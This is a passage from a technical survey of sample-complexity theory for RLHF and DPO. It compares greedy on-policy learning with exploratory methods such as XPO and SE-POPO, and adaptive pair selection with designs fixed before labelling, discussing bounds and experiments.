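Second, the greedy learner also succeeds offline. For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues prove that

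(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·C_ref·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons are enough, where C_ref measures how well the data cover pairs from the reference policy. It is 1 when the data match the reference policy's own pairs. Since the same rate of 1/ε holds with and without new labels, these theorems give no reason to prefer online collection. What they show is that the KL-regularised objective makes greedy learning safe. For small β the safety is expensive: the factor in front of C_ref·log(N/δ)/ε is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1.

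Wu and colleagues describe their offline condition as single-policy coverage, but the policy that must be covered is π_ref. By the density-ratio bound, a dataset that covers π_ref also covers every candidate policy, up to a factor exponential in 1/β. This is why a greedy learner can succeed here even though it failed in the example of Zhu and colleagues, where the lopsided dataset had only one informative label and performance was measured by plain reward.

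The same observation explains Wu and colleagues' result for general preferences. Huang and colleagues proved that, in this setting, covering one good policy is not enough without a KL term in the objective. With the KL term and data that cover the reference policy, Wu and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate, but the constant now contains exp(8/β), which is about 5×10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

Their simulations used six possible responses, five-dimensional features and labels from a known preference model. Greedy sampling converged about as fast as two optimistic alternatives but had slightly higher cumulative regret. All runs used β = 1, so they did not test the small values of β at which the exponential factor would matter.

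### Learning only which response is best

A learner may identify the best response long before its policy has all the probabilities right. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies how quickly a greedy learner does this. He measures temperature-zero regret, the reward a user loses by always taking the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The learner still samples both responses in each comparison from its ordinary randomised policy.

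Kang proves that in the online setting the expected total of this regret stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. In the offline setting, with pairs drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so order log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to bring it down to ε.

Both results depend on a margin, meaning that for every reward function in the class, the best response must beat every alternative by at least a fixed amount on almost every prompt. Kang shows that a candidate reward function then has either zero regret or at least some fixed amount. A function with positive regret also fits the true preferences worse by a fixed amount, so the chance that maximum-likelihood fitting selects such a function falls exponentially with the number of labels. Summed over rounds, these chances form a geometric series, so the total stays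 bounded.

The bounds depend on constants that are unknown or can be very large. The gap in fit is proved positive by a compactness argument, which gives no estimate of its size. The gap also depends on how often the compared pairs distinguish the competing reward functions, so thin coverage remains a problem. For pairwise comparisons, the online bound contains a further factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = ½ and β = 0.1, this factor is about 2×10¹⁷. The offline bound lacks it because the pairs already come from the reference policy. This difference is an artefact of the proof and is not evidence that offline collection is better.

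| Source | What the bound measures | New labels during training | Fixed pairs from π_ref | Main hidden factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | distance from θ* | squared error of order R²/n after enough rounds | squared error at least of order C(R)/n | d, 1/λ, exp(4βR) |
| Wu and colleagues | shortfall in J | total of order log T | order 1/ε comparisons | exp(1/β) online, exp(2/β) offline |
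| Kang | reward lost by the top-ranked response | bounded total | order log(1/ε) comparisons | margin, reward class, exp(8B/β) online |

Only the first row contains a lower bound for the offline learner, so only that row proves a separation.

Kang's simulations reuse the setting of Wu and colleagues with β equal to 1, ½ and ⅓. In each case the regret of the top-ranked response was close to zero well before round 100. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline over the first 1,000 comparisons better than a 1/n curve did (R² of 0.875 against 0.656, on a logarithmic scale). Kang's program had to draw 47 random problems to find one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The margin condition is therefore strong even with six responses, and a language model can often write two answers that are almost equally good.

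This measure suits a reward model that ranks a few finished answers. It is less relevant to a chatbot that samples from its policy, since nobody can search all possible responses for the one with the highest estimated reward.

### Experiments with a reward model as annotator

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on language models. In 2024 work that they cite, Guo and colleagues had already tried the idea with a language model as the annotator, and Xu and colleagues with a classifier. Kim and colleagues used reward models to supply the labels. No person judged a response during training, so the experiments are offline by the definition in the first section. They can still test the coverage argument if we treat the reward model as an annotator whose preferences are correct.

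The first test used the TL;DR summarisation data and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries per post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs, and DPO trained the policy on the new labels at β = 0.1. The offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. GPT-5-mini compared the summaries from each version with those of the starting model. Averaged over five runs, on-policy training reached a clearly higher win rate and a higher reward score, while offline training levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

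The on-policy model trained on five sets of labels, while the offline model trained on one set five times. The result therefore shows that new labels beat repeated use of old ones. The theory predicts that labels on the current model's responses beat an equal number of new labels on the starting model's responses, which this comparison does not test. A fair test would also give the offline model five sets of labels, all on responses written by the starting model.

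The second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and another reward model, ArmoRM, as the annotator. Besides DPO, it included distillation methods, which fit the policy to the reward model's scores instead of to wins and losses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. The starting model scored 32.0.

| Method | Fixed pairs, final pass | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
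|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

With DPO, three on-policy rounds scored 4.2 points higher than three passes over fixed pairs, although the on-policy model was behind after the first round. But the offline DPO model did better on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions (65.6 against 64.5), and on TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5).

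Distillation also has a theoretical advantage when a reward model is the annotator. Learning from the reward model's scores avoids the noise in Bradley–Terry labels, each of which is a biased coin flip. Kim and colleagues prove that, under a different coverage condition, on-policy distillation reduces the error in the policy's implied rewards at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. More sampling cannot reduce this error below the reward model's own.

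REBEL, one of the distillation methods, got worse after its third round, as Kim and colleagues had predicted. It penalises each new policy for departing from the previous policy rather than from the original reference. If every round succeeds perfectly with the same β, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(K·r/β), which is the best policy for a penalty of β/K. Five rounds at β = 0.05 would then produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.01, and with enough rounds the model would give only its highest-reward response. The calibrated version subtracts the reward already implied by the current policy before fitting the next policy, and its score was still rising in the fifth round.

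## The case that exploration must be deliberate

Labelling the model's own responses works once the first batch contains enough good ones. If the reference policy rarely writes one, the model doesn't improve, and its next batch is no more useful than the last. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can stay stuck like this for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. They argue that a learner should deliberately look for unfamiliar responses instead of waiting for them to turn up.

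### A good response that never turns up

Their Proposition 2.1 uses one prompt and two responses. A has reward 1 and B has reward ½, but the reference policy produces A with probability only p = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between two policies, the reference policy and π*. Online DPO starts from the reference policy. In this example, it gets one labelled pair per round and refits to all the labels so far.

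In the early rounds nearly every pair is B against B. Such a pair has a DPO loss of log 2 under every policy, so its label carries no information and the two candidates fit the data equally well. The proof has the learner keep the reference policy in a tie, and gradient training would do the same because the loss is flat there. The learner therefore keeps drawing pairs from the reference policy until A appears. After ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, the chance that A has still not appeared is at least 25%, and close to 37% when p is small. Until then, the learner falls short of the best J by at least 1/8, since always answering A would earn 1 and incur a KL penalty of only β log(1/p) = 1/8.

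Every pair comes from the current model, so stale data does not explain this failure. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset also fails on the same construction, as does iterative DPO, which labels a large batch in each round instead of one pair.

The proposition's bound is exp(1/(8β))/2 rounds, which is much smaller than exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, but the bound's formula gives fewer than two rounds. Xie and colleagues also state the proposition only for β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, so it doesn't cover β = 0.1. The bound is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 260 at β = 0.02 and 11,000 at β = 0.0125.

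The 8 in the exponent comes from a cautious choice of example. If the rewards are instead 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces A about once in 1,800 responses, the same argument works at β = 0.1. Online DPO then has a 37% chance of seeing only B for the first 900 rounds, during which its policy stays about 0.26 below the optimal J. The problem can therefore be serious at ordinary values of β, but 22,000 is an upper bound on the density ratio of π*, and no one has shown that online DPO needs that many labels.

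### How XPO adds optimism

Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). It differs from online DPO in two ways. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and the learner minimises

DPO loss, summed over all comparisons so far + α · Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i),

where ỹ_i is the reference policy's response in round i and α is a small positive weight. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already writes, so probability moves to less familiar ones. The DPO loss pulls it back wherever the labels have shown an unfamiliar response to be bad.

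It is not obvious that this counts as optimism, since nothing in the formula mentions uncertainty. The closed form from the first section makes the connection. Any policy π is the best one for its implied reward r_π, so log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r_π(y)/β − log Z_π. Averaging over responses from the reference policy gives

−β · E_ref[log π(y)] = β log Z_π − E_ref[r_π(y)] + a constant.

Here β log Z_π is the highest J that any policy could reach if π's implied reward r_π were the true reward, and E_ref[r_π] is the reference policy's expected reward under r_π. Their difference is the largest improvement over the reference policy that would be possible if r_π were correct. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore picks the one for which this difference is largest. If the improvement is real, the learner has found a better policy; otherwise, the new responses lose their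 comparisons, which shows the learner that the implied reward was wrong.

In the two-response example, XPO adopts π* after one label on a B–B pair. Both candidates still fit the data equally well, but π* gives B a lower probability, so XPO selects it for any positive α. XPO's next pairs compare A with B.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same idea in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method, VPO, takes each candidate reward's log-likelihood and adds or subtracts the best value achievable under that reward. Adding the value makes the learner optimistic, which suits online collection, while subtracting it makes the learner pessimistic, which suits a fixed dataset. Xie and colleagues point out that VPO's online guarantee covers only linear rewards and still depends exponentially on the KL weight.

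### Coverability

XPO's guarantee depends on the coverability coefficient of the policy class Π:

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of [ max over π in Π and over y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ].

Coverability measures the best dataset that anyone could have designed for the whole class, even if no available model could generate it, while an ordinary coverage coefficient measures a particular dataset. With one prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the largest probability that any policy in Π gives it, and C_cov is the sum of those largest probabilities. This sum cannot exceed the number of policies or the number of responses. In the two-response example it is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy produces A.

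For a language model, the coefficient C_cov could be small or enormous. It is close to a million if Π contains, for each of a million responses, a policy that nearly always gives that response. The bound can be smaller when the rewards have structure. Xie and colleagues prove a more general version of their theorem in which, for linear rewards, the bound grows polynomially with the number of features.

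The main theorem assumes that Π contains π* and that β|log(π/π_ref)| is at most V for every policy in Π. For rewards between 0 and R, XPO comes within ε of the best J after a number of comparisons of order

(V + R)² · exp(4R) · C_cov(Π) · log|Π| / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Nothing in this bound is exponential in 1/β. A learner can therefore make β very small and also obtain a guarantee for plain expected reward.

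XPO's upper bound is loose, however. In the two-response example with ε = 0.1, it is about 14,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although XPO adopts the right policy after one comparison. Online DPO's lower bound exceeds 14,000 only when β is below about 0.012. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for XPO when β is very small, but it does not show which method needs fewer labels at the values developers normally use.

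Xie and colleagues also ran three rounds of XPO and of iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.1, with a preference model supplying the labels.

| After three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.8 | 59.7 |

According to the paper, repeating a run with another random seed can move the two chat scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than the gaps in the first two rows. The runs also departed from the theory by drawing both responses in each pair from the current policy and setting α to zero in the last round.

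### Why the opponent matters when rewards differ a lot

XPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β but keeps a factor of exp(4R), which is about 55 when rewards span a range of 1 and 485 million when they span a range of 5. Xie and colleagues considered such an exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with a much higher reward is almost certain to win. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the factor instead to the choice of opponent.

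Suppose a good response has reward 10, a better one has reward 11, and the learner compares each with a reference response of reward 0. The reference response wins about 45 comparisons in a million against the good response and 17 in a million against the better one. Telling the good and better responses apart reliably would take several hundred thousand labels. If the learner compares them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 11 labels are enough for 95% confidence. A method like XPO, which always draws one response from the reference policy, gets less information from each label as its own policy improves.

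Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent during training, which runs in about R stages. Within each stage, one fixed policy supplies the second response in every pair. At the end of the stage, the newly trained policy replaces it. SE-POPO's bonus also differs from XPO's in rewarding a high predicted win rate against the current opponent rather than a high predicted value.

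The proof rests on an inequality between rewards and win rates. Let y* be the best response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

A learner whose win rate is close to the best possible then also has close to the best reward, and the conversion introduces a factor of 20R instead of an exponential one. The condition can fail when the opponent is weak, because y's reward may be much higher than the opponent's. But the best response beats a weak opponent almost always, so a learner with nearly the same win rate must beat it most of the time, and even a 73% win rate means the learner's reward is higher by 1. Each stage therefore raises the opponent's reward by roughly a constant until the opponent is good enough for the inequality to apply.

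The resulting number of comparisons is of order d·R⁷·log N/ε² for plain expected reward, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, far below exp(4R). The theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T over T rounds per stage and assumes each preference's probability is a linear function of d known features. Chen and colleagues extend it to other preference models by using a more general measure of complexity.

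Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent, using iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After three rounds, the model trained against its own responses beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the model trained against the reference policy's responses. They report a much larger difference in average reward, with little progress between the second and third rounds for the model trained against the reference policy's responses. The third-round averages they print favor that model instead, but the two entries look swapped, because one matches their main result for the other method.

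Xie and colleagues warn that when β is small, a learner that always draws both responses from the current policy may fail to explore, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. The greedy learner in the previous section fails this way because it settles on one answer and then compares it only with itself. SE-POPO avoids this problem by keeping the opponent fixed within each stage.

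### Few labels may still require many samples

XPO's theorem bounds only the number of labels. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, also count the responses a learner draws from a model, labelled or not, as a stand-in for computing time. They prove that when coverage is poor, every learner must draw many responses, even one that explores deliberately.

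In their setting the policies are softmax functions of linear features. The learner knows the features of a response only after drawing it. One version of the setting lets it sample from the reference policy alone, and a more generous version lets it sample from any policy in the class. The lower bound holds even in the generous version. Suppose rewards span a range of 1 and the coverage coefficient of π* can be as large as C. Unless the learner labels at least an eighth as many responses as exist, it must draw at least of order

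min( exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C )

samples, where d is the number of features.

The proof constructs a problem with one good response among many. The reference policy almost never produces it, and another policy in the class is likely to produce it only if its parameters point in nearly the right direction. The learner must either try directions one at a time, when the number of directions grows exponentially with d, or draw about C responses from the reference policy until the good one appears.

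The table compares this bound with Proposition 2.1 for rewards with a range of 1. The third column ignores constants and assumes that d is at least 1/β³ and that C is not the smallest term.

| β | Rounds in which online DPO may never see the good response | Samples that any learner needs | Largest possible coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | outside the stated range | 150 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 22,000 | 490 million |
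| 0.02 | 260 | 7×10¹⁰ | 5×10²¹ |
| 0.0125 | 11,000 | 2×10¹⁷ | 6×10³⁴ |

The assumption about d is strong, requiring 125,000 features at β = 0.02. With 4,000 features, the bound never exceeds about 2,800 samples, whatever the values of β and C, because the learner can search a space of that size with fewer samples.

XPO's guarantee has no term for how well the reference policy covers π*. This is compatible with the theorem, because XPO can need few labels and still require a great deal of computation. It draws only two responses per label, but it must first find its next policy, and the guarantee assumes that it can do so exactly, without counting the computation. The DPO loss involves only responses that the learner has already drawn. The optimistic term, however, contains log π, whose normalising constant sums over every possible response. Under Foster and colleagues' rules, a learner that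 has not drawn those responses cannot compute that sum.

Unlike the model in this setting, a real language model writes token by token, so a developer can compute the log-probability of any given text directly, without summing over all the others. This makes XPO's loss easy to evaluate, as Xie and colleagues' implementation does, but minimising it remains difficult.

### Whether anyone can compute an optimistic policy

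Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the optimistic term makes their loss non-convex, even for linear softmax policies, and expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. Foster and colleagues prove that, for these policies, no algorithm that requests labels only on responses drawn from policies in the class can both keep the number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and run in polynomial time, even if its running time may grow polynomially with exp(1/β). This result covers online DPO, XPO and any other method that explores by changing the training loss. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems have no fast algorithm.

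The proof turns exploration into a logic problem in which each response stands for a clause in a formula, and the hidden reward parameters stand for an assignment of true and false that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Almost every policy in the class puts nearly all its probability on one useless response. The exceptions are policies whose parameters satisfy a large share of the clauses, and finding those is the hard problem.

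Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets around this result by choosing responses outside the policy class. It has two phases.

1. The learner draws many pairs from the reference policy. It requests labels for a pair only if the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that the pairs labelled so far cover badly. With d features this can happen only a limited number of times, however many pairs the learner draws.
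2. The learner fits a reward to its labels and samples from the policy that is best for that reward, with one change. Wherever the labelled pairs give too little information about a response, it sets the estimated reward difference to zero. It produces these samples by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most of the draws. It then has the survivors labelled, refits the reward and repeats.

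Its theorem is for numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues note that the method extends readily to comparisons. Up to logarithms, it needs about N = R²d²/(β·min(ε, β)) labels and C·(R²/β²)·N² samples, where C is the coverage coefficient of π*. The label count does not depend on coverage, and for small ε it grows as 1/ε, whereas XPO's bound grows as 1/ε². With 10 features, R = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 labels but 10 billion times C samples, before constants. The trained policy is slow to use because each answer takes about C draws from the reference policy.

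A variant works token by token and replaces C with the largest density ratio for a single token. That ratio can be 2 even when the ratio for a whole response of 100 tokens is above 10³⁰. But the variant assumes that π* has a linear softmax form at every token, which linear rewards over whole responses do not guarantee.

### What divides the greedy and exploratory views

Kim and colleagues, who favour greedy collection, describe the results of Xie and of Foster as limits on any learner that starts from the reference policy, online or offline. Neither paper proves a limit on labels that broad, because Xie and colleagues' Proposition 2.1 applies only to DPO and its variants, and Foster and colleagues' theorem bounds the number of sampled responses, not labels. Both sides accept that poor coverage at the start makes learning harder. On-policy DPO then needs many labels, because its first batch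 must be about as large as the coverage number. A learner that explores can avoid most of those labels, but it must draw many unlabelled responses or solve a hard optimisation problem.

Wu and colleagues' regret bound for greedy sampling fits this account. It contains a factor of exp(1/β), and the construction in Proposition 2.1 shows that some exponential factor is unavoidable if ties are broken in favor of the reference policy. Pairing each response with one from the reference policy does not help in that construction, because the current policy and the reference policy are the same.

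Researchers disagree about how much initial sampling is needed in practice. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing pre-trained models covered the tasks of interest well. Good coverage makes SpannerSampling look more feasible, but it also weakens the case against greedy learning, because the first batch then need not be so large. Chen and colleagues' chat experiments also suggest good coverage. Iterative DPO with no exploration bonus raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 10.2 to 36.1 in three rounds, while XPO reached 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. On new prompts like those used in training, judged by the reward model that had supplied the labels, the win rates were 72.4% for iterative DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. Iterative DPO would not have improved so much if the reference model had almost never written good answers.

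Those tests do not cover the case that motivates Xie and colleagues, where a correct answer, such as a new proof, is easy to recognise but very unlikely to appear by chance. If the model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, greedy learning needs around a million labels before it has a correct proof to learn from. Drawing a million attempts and labelling only the unusual ones could be practical if the learner can identify them.

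Kim and colleagues also object that exploratory methods require "complex, often impractical objectives". The hardness theorem supports this objection for linear softmax policies in the worst case. In practice, developers run gradient descent on XPO's loss without trouble, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is the optimistic one. The practical version of SE-POPO also drops part of its bonus, because sampling from the current policy during each update was too slow. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with either method wrote slightly longer answers than those trained with iterative DPO. They attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of responses the learner has already sampled and so encourages longer ones. Longer answers are less familiar to the learner, but that has little to do with whether they are better.

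## Whether the gain comes from adapting or from choosing better pairs

The online methods described so far label pairs that a fixed dataset lacks, and they choose those pairs after seeing earlier answers. If the better pairs account for the gain, a developer could write a good list of pairs in advance, send it to annotators once and skip the retraining between batches. The literature on ranking separates adapting from choosing better pairs. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) calls a learner adaptive if the outcomes of earlier comparisons influence which pair it requests next, and non-adaptive if it fixes all its pairs before collecting any data.

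### Sorting, where the answers matter

Suppose a learner has to rank 100 items by comparing pairs, and every answer is correct. There are 100! possible rankings, and in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of those remaining. The learner therefore needs at least 525 comparisons, since log₂(100!) ≈ 524.8.

Binary insertion comes close to this. It adds items one at a time to a sorted list. The k-th item has k possible places, and comparing it with the middle item of the remaining stretch halves them each time, so it takes at most log₂ k comparisons, rounded up. Over all 100 items these add up to 573. (Merge insertion, a more elaborate method, needs at most 534.)

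A fixed list has to contain all 4,950 pairs. If it omits a pair, those two items may be neighbours in the true ranking, and swapping two neighbours changes no other answer. Drawing pairs at random is worse still, because many draws repeat earlier ones. The draws have to include all 99 pairs of neighbours. While k of these are missing, it takes 4,950/k draws on average to hit the next one, so the total is

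4,950 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/99) ≈ 25,600.

Without repeats, the average falls to about 4,900. The fair comparison between adaptive and fixed is therefore 573 against 4,950.

| Task, with every answer correct | Adaptive learner | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 100 items | at most 573 | 4,950 |
| Find the best of 100 items | 99 | 4,950 |
| Rank 100 points on a line by distance from an unknown point | 13 | 4,950 |

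An adaptive learner can find the best item by running a knockout tournament, in which each comparison eliminates one item. A fixed list of comparisons that omits a pair cannot identify the best item when that pair is the top two.

The last row is a special case of the problem that Jamieson and Nowak studied in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). The items have known positions in a d-dimensional space, and a person ranks them by distance from an ideal point that the learner doesn't know. On a line, comparing two items shows which side of their midpoint the ideal point is on. The 4,950 midpoints cut the line into 4,951 segments, one for each possible ranking, and binary search finds the right segment in 13 comparisons.

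When n items have known positions in d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d), far more slowly than n!. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the items in random order and requests a comparison only when the known positions and earlier answers don't already imply the result. If all possible rankings are equally likely, it needs on the order of d·log n comparisons on average. A learner that draws m of the N pairs at random identifies the ranking with probability at most about (m/N)^d, so for a 50% chance it needs at least about 71% of all pairs in two dimensions and 93% in ten.

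Adapting can also help when the answers are noisy. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) gives a case where finding the top k of n items takes about n³ comparisons with random pairs and about n² with adaptive ones, up to logarithmic factors. An item's score is its chance of beating a random rival. If the scores are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones differ by about 1/n, and detecting a difference that small takes about n² comparisons per item. Random pairing needs that many for every item because it compares them all equally often. An adaptive learner stops testing an item once it is clearly above or below the cut between the top k and the rest. An item j places from the cut takes about (n/j)² comparisons, so the total over all items is about n².

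The case for adapting is weaker under the Bradley–Terry model, because win rates show how large the reward gaps are. If A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, B's reward is higher than A's by about 1. A fixed list that compares every item with C can therefore rank all of them, given enough labels. This stops working when the gaps are large. If A and B both beat C nearly every time, the labels show little about which of the two is better, and the learner faces the same problem as in sorting.

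### A uniform sampler that misses one prompt

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove a lower bound that seems to favor adapting. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The difference in features, first response minus second, is (1, 0) on N − 1 ordinary prompts and (−½, √3/2) on one rare prompt. The true weights are α·(½, √3/2), so the first response scores α/2 higher than the second on every prompt.

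The learner draws T prompts uniformly from N, collects one label on each, fits weights of length at most α by maximum likelihood and acts greedily. It misses the rare prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)^T. Das and colleagues set α = 2·log(N − 1), which makes each label favour the better response with probability 1 − 1/N. The probability that the learner misses the rare prompt and sees only correct labels is therefore (1 − 1/N)^(2T). In that case, maximum likelihood gives the weights (α, 0), and the learner picks the wrong response to the rare prompt, losing α/2. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this happens 90% of the time and the loss is 9.2.

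The loss is this large because Das and colleagues define error as a maximum over prompts. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is about 0.0009, so the same learner is almost optimal in expected reward, the measure most of the earlier theorems use.

Pessimism would not solve the problem at the worst prompt. The ordinary prompts never test the second feature, so the learner needs a label on the rare prompt.

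A developer who knows the features can see before any labelling that one prompt differs from the rest, and can include it in a fixed list without adapting. Two comparisons are then enough, one on an ordinary prompt and one on the rare prompt. Their feature differences are 120 degrees apart and the true weights point exactly halfway between them, so if both labels favour the better response, maximum likelihood recovers the true weights exactly. With 10,000 prompts, the probability that both labels do so is 99.98%. The theorem therefore establishes a gap between good and bad selection, but not between adaptive and fixed selection.

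The same is true of much of the evidence for APO, the algorithm that Das and colleagues propose. APO requests a label for the prompt and pair of responses it is most uncertain about. In the theoretical version, that uncertainty depends slightly on earlier labels. The practical version computes it from the features alone, and Das and colleagues say that this does not affect their guarantee, an error of order d·√(κ/T) up to logarithms and the size of the weights. Since the features come from a frozen model, a developer could list all the pairs to label before collecting any labels, as with the similar rule that Zhu and colleagues suggest.

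In a test with GPT-2 on film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. This is good evidence for choosing pairs carefully, but APO's choices in that test did not depend on the labels.

### Lists designed before labelling

Optimal design is a general statistical method for writing such lists. A design gives each available pair a share w of the labels. If z is the difference between the features of a pair's two responses, and M is the sum of w·z·zᵀ over all available pairs, then after T labels the squared uncertainty about that pair's reward gap is proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z/T. A G-optimal design makes the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z as small as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is d, the number of features, however many pairs are available.

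In the earlier example, responses are long or short and polite or curt. One list splits the labels between pairs that differ only in length and pairs that differ only in politeness. Its largest uncertainty is 4, for pairs that differ in both. Another list compares long polite responses with short curt ones half the time, and long curt responses with short polite ones the other half. Every label then gives information about both features, so the largest uncertainty is 2 and the developer needs half as many labels.

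Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply this method to preference data. They compute an approximately optimal design from a pool of prompts and responses, have annotators label the resulting list, and fit the reward once. The error in the estimated weights, measured with the matrix of the labelled pairs, is of order √d. Under this design, converting that error into a bound on the shortfall at any prompt multiplies it by at most about √(d/T), so the expected shortfall at the worst prompt is of order d/√T, up to a logarithm.

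They also prove that for d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², every algorithm has a shortfall of at least d·e^(−5)/(4√T) on some problem. The proof adds up the information from each label, using an identity that holds even when the choice of each pair depends on earlier answers. So for linear rewards of bounded size, adapting cannot improve the worst-case rate.

Adapting could still save many labels. The constant is about 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower bound. Because the error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, the corresponding bounds on the number of labels needed differ by a factor of more than 300 million. An adaptive method that needed a thousand times fewer labels would contradict neither theorem.

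Scheid and colleagues also limit the features and the weights to a length of at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds 2. A label on a pair with a gap of 2 carries 42% as much information as a label on a tied pair. A developer who doesn't know the gaps therefore loses little information by ignoring them when choosing pairs.

The developer needs to see the whole pool of prompts before choosing pairs. Scheid and colleagues construct a sequence of prompts on which no algorithm's shortfall goes to zero if it must choose a pair for each prompt before seeing the next. This holds even for algorithms that adapt to the answers.

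### A designed list combined with on-policy samples

On its own, on-policy DPO needs a first batch about as large as the coverage number C(R). Kim and colleagues remove this requirement by mixing in pairs from what they call a preferential G-optimal design, which they compute before training.

Kim and colleagues construct the design in two steps. First, for each prompt, they find the distribution over responses that best covers how the features vary around their average. They subtract the average because only differences affect the labels. Then they compute a G-optimal design over all prompts and responses with these centred features, and keep only the share of labels it gives each prompt. The largest uncertainty under the combined design is at most d², and they leave open whether it can be reduced to order d. Scheid and colleagues reach d, but they choose each pair directly, whereas Kim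 and colleagues draw the two responses independently.

Training takes two rounds of n pairs each. In each round, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from the design, and DPO fits a new policy to the labels. After the first round, the designed half makes the estimated reward differences roughly right for every response, including those that the reference policy rarely generates. The new policy therefore covers π* well, and in the second round its responses give precise estimates for the responses that π* is likely to generate.

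The theorem assumes that β is of order 1/R and that the target error ε is at most of order 1/d. It then needs

n of order d·R²/ε²

pairs per round, up to logarithms. The error here is the typical error in θ·φ on responses from π*. With d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 25,000 pairs per round before constants, whatever the coverage number is. The theorem also drops the earlier assumption that the features vary in every direction under π*.

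The same inequalities show how much of this the design could guarantee on its own. After one round its average squared error is of order d·R²/n, but the squared error on any particular response can be d² times larger, so a single batch from the design would need on the order of d³·R²/ε² pairs to guarantee the same accuracy. The second round reduces this by a factor of d², or 100 in the example. Choosing the pairs directly, as Scheid and colleagues do, would reduce it by a factor of d without adapting. These comparisons are between upper bounds, though, so they don't rule out a better fixed list that achieves the full d² reduction.

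The method assumes that the developer knows the features of every possible response from the start. It therefore doesn't conflict with Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples, which applies when the learner has to draw a response to find out its features. The developer also has to compute a separate design for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues don't know whether this can be avoided in general.

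### Why a label's value depends on the unknown gap

A developer can tell from the features what a comparison tests, but not how large the reward gap is. A label on a pair with a gap of 5 carries about 1/38 as much information about the gap as a label on a tie, and at a gap of 10 the fraction is about 1/5,500. The developer can learn which pairs are close only from earlier answers, which is also why Chen and colleagues replace the opponent as the policy improves.

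*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) builds an adaptive method on this fact. Each prompt has two responses, and the learner has to predict the better one for every prompt. The method keeps a confidence interval for each reward gap. If an interval lies entirely above zero, the better response is already identified, however wide the interval is. More labels are useful only where an interval still contains zero. A G-optimal design depends only on the widths of the intervals, so it keeps collecting labels for pairs that are already decided.

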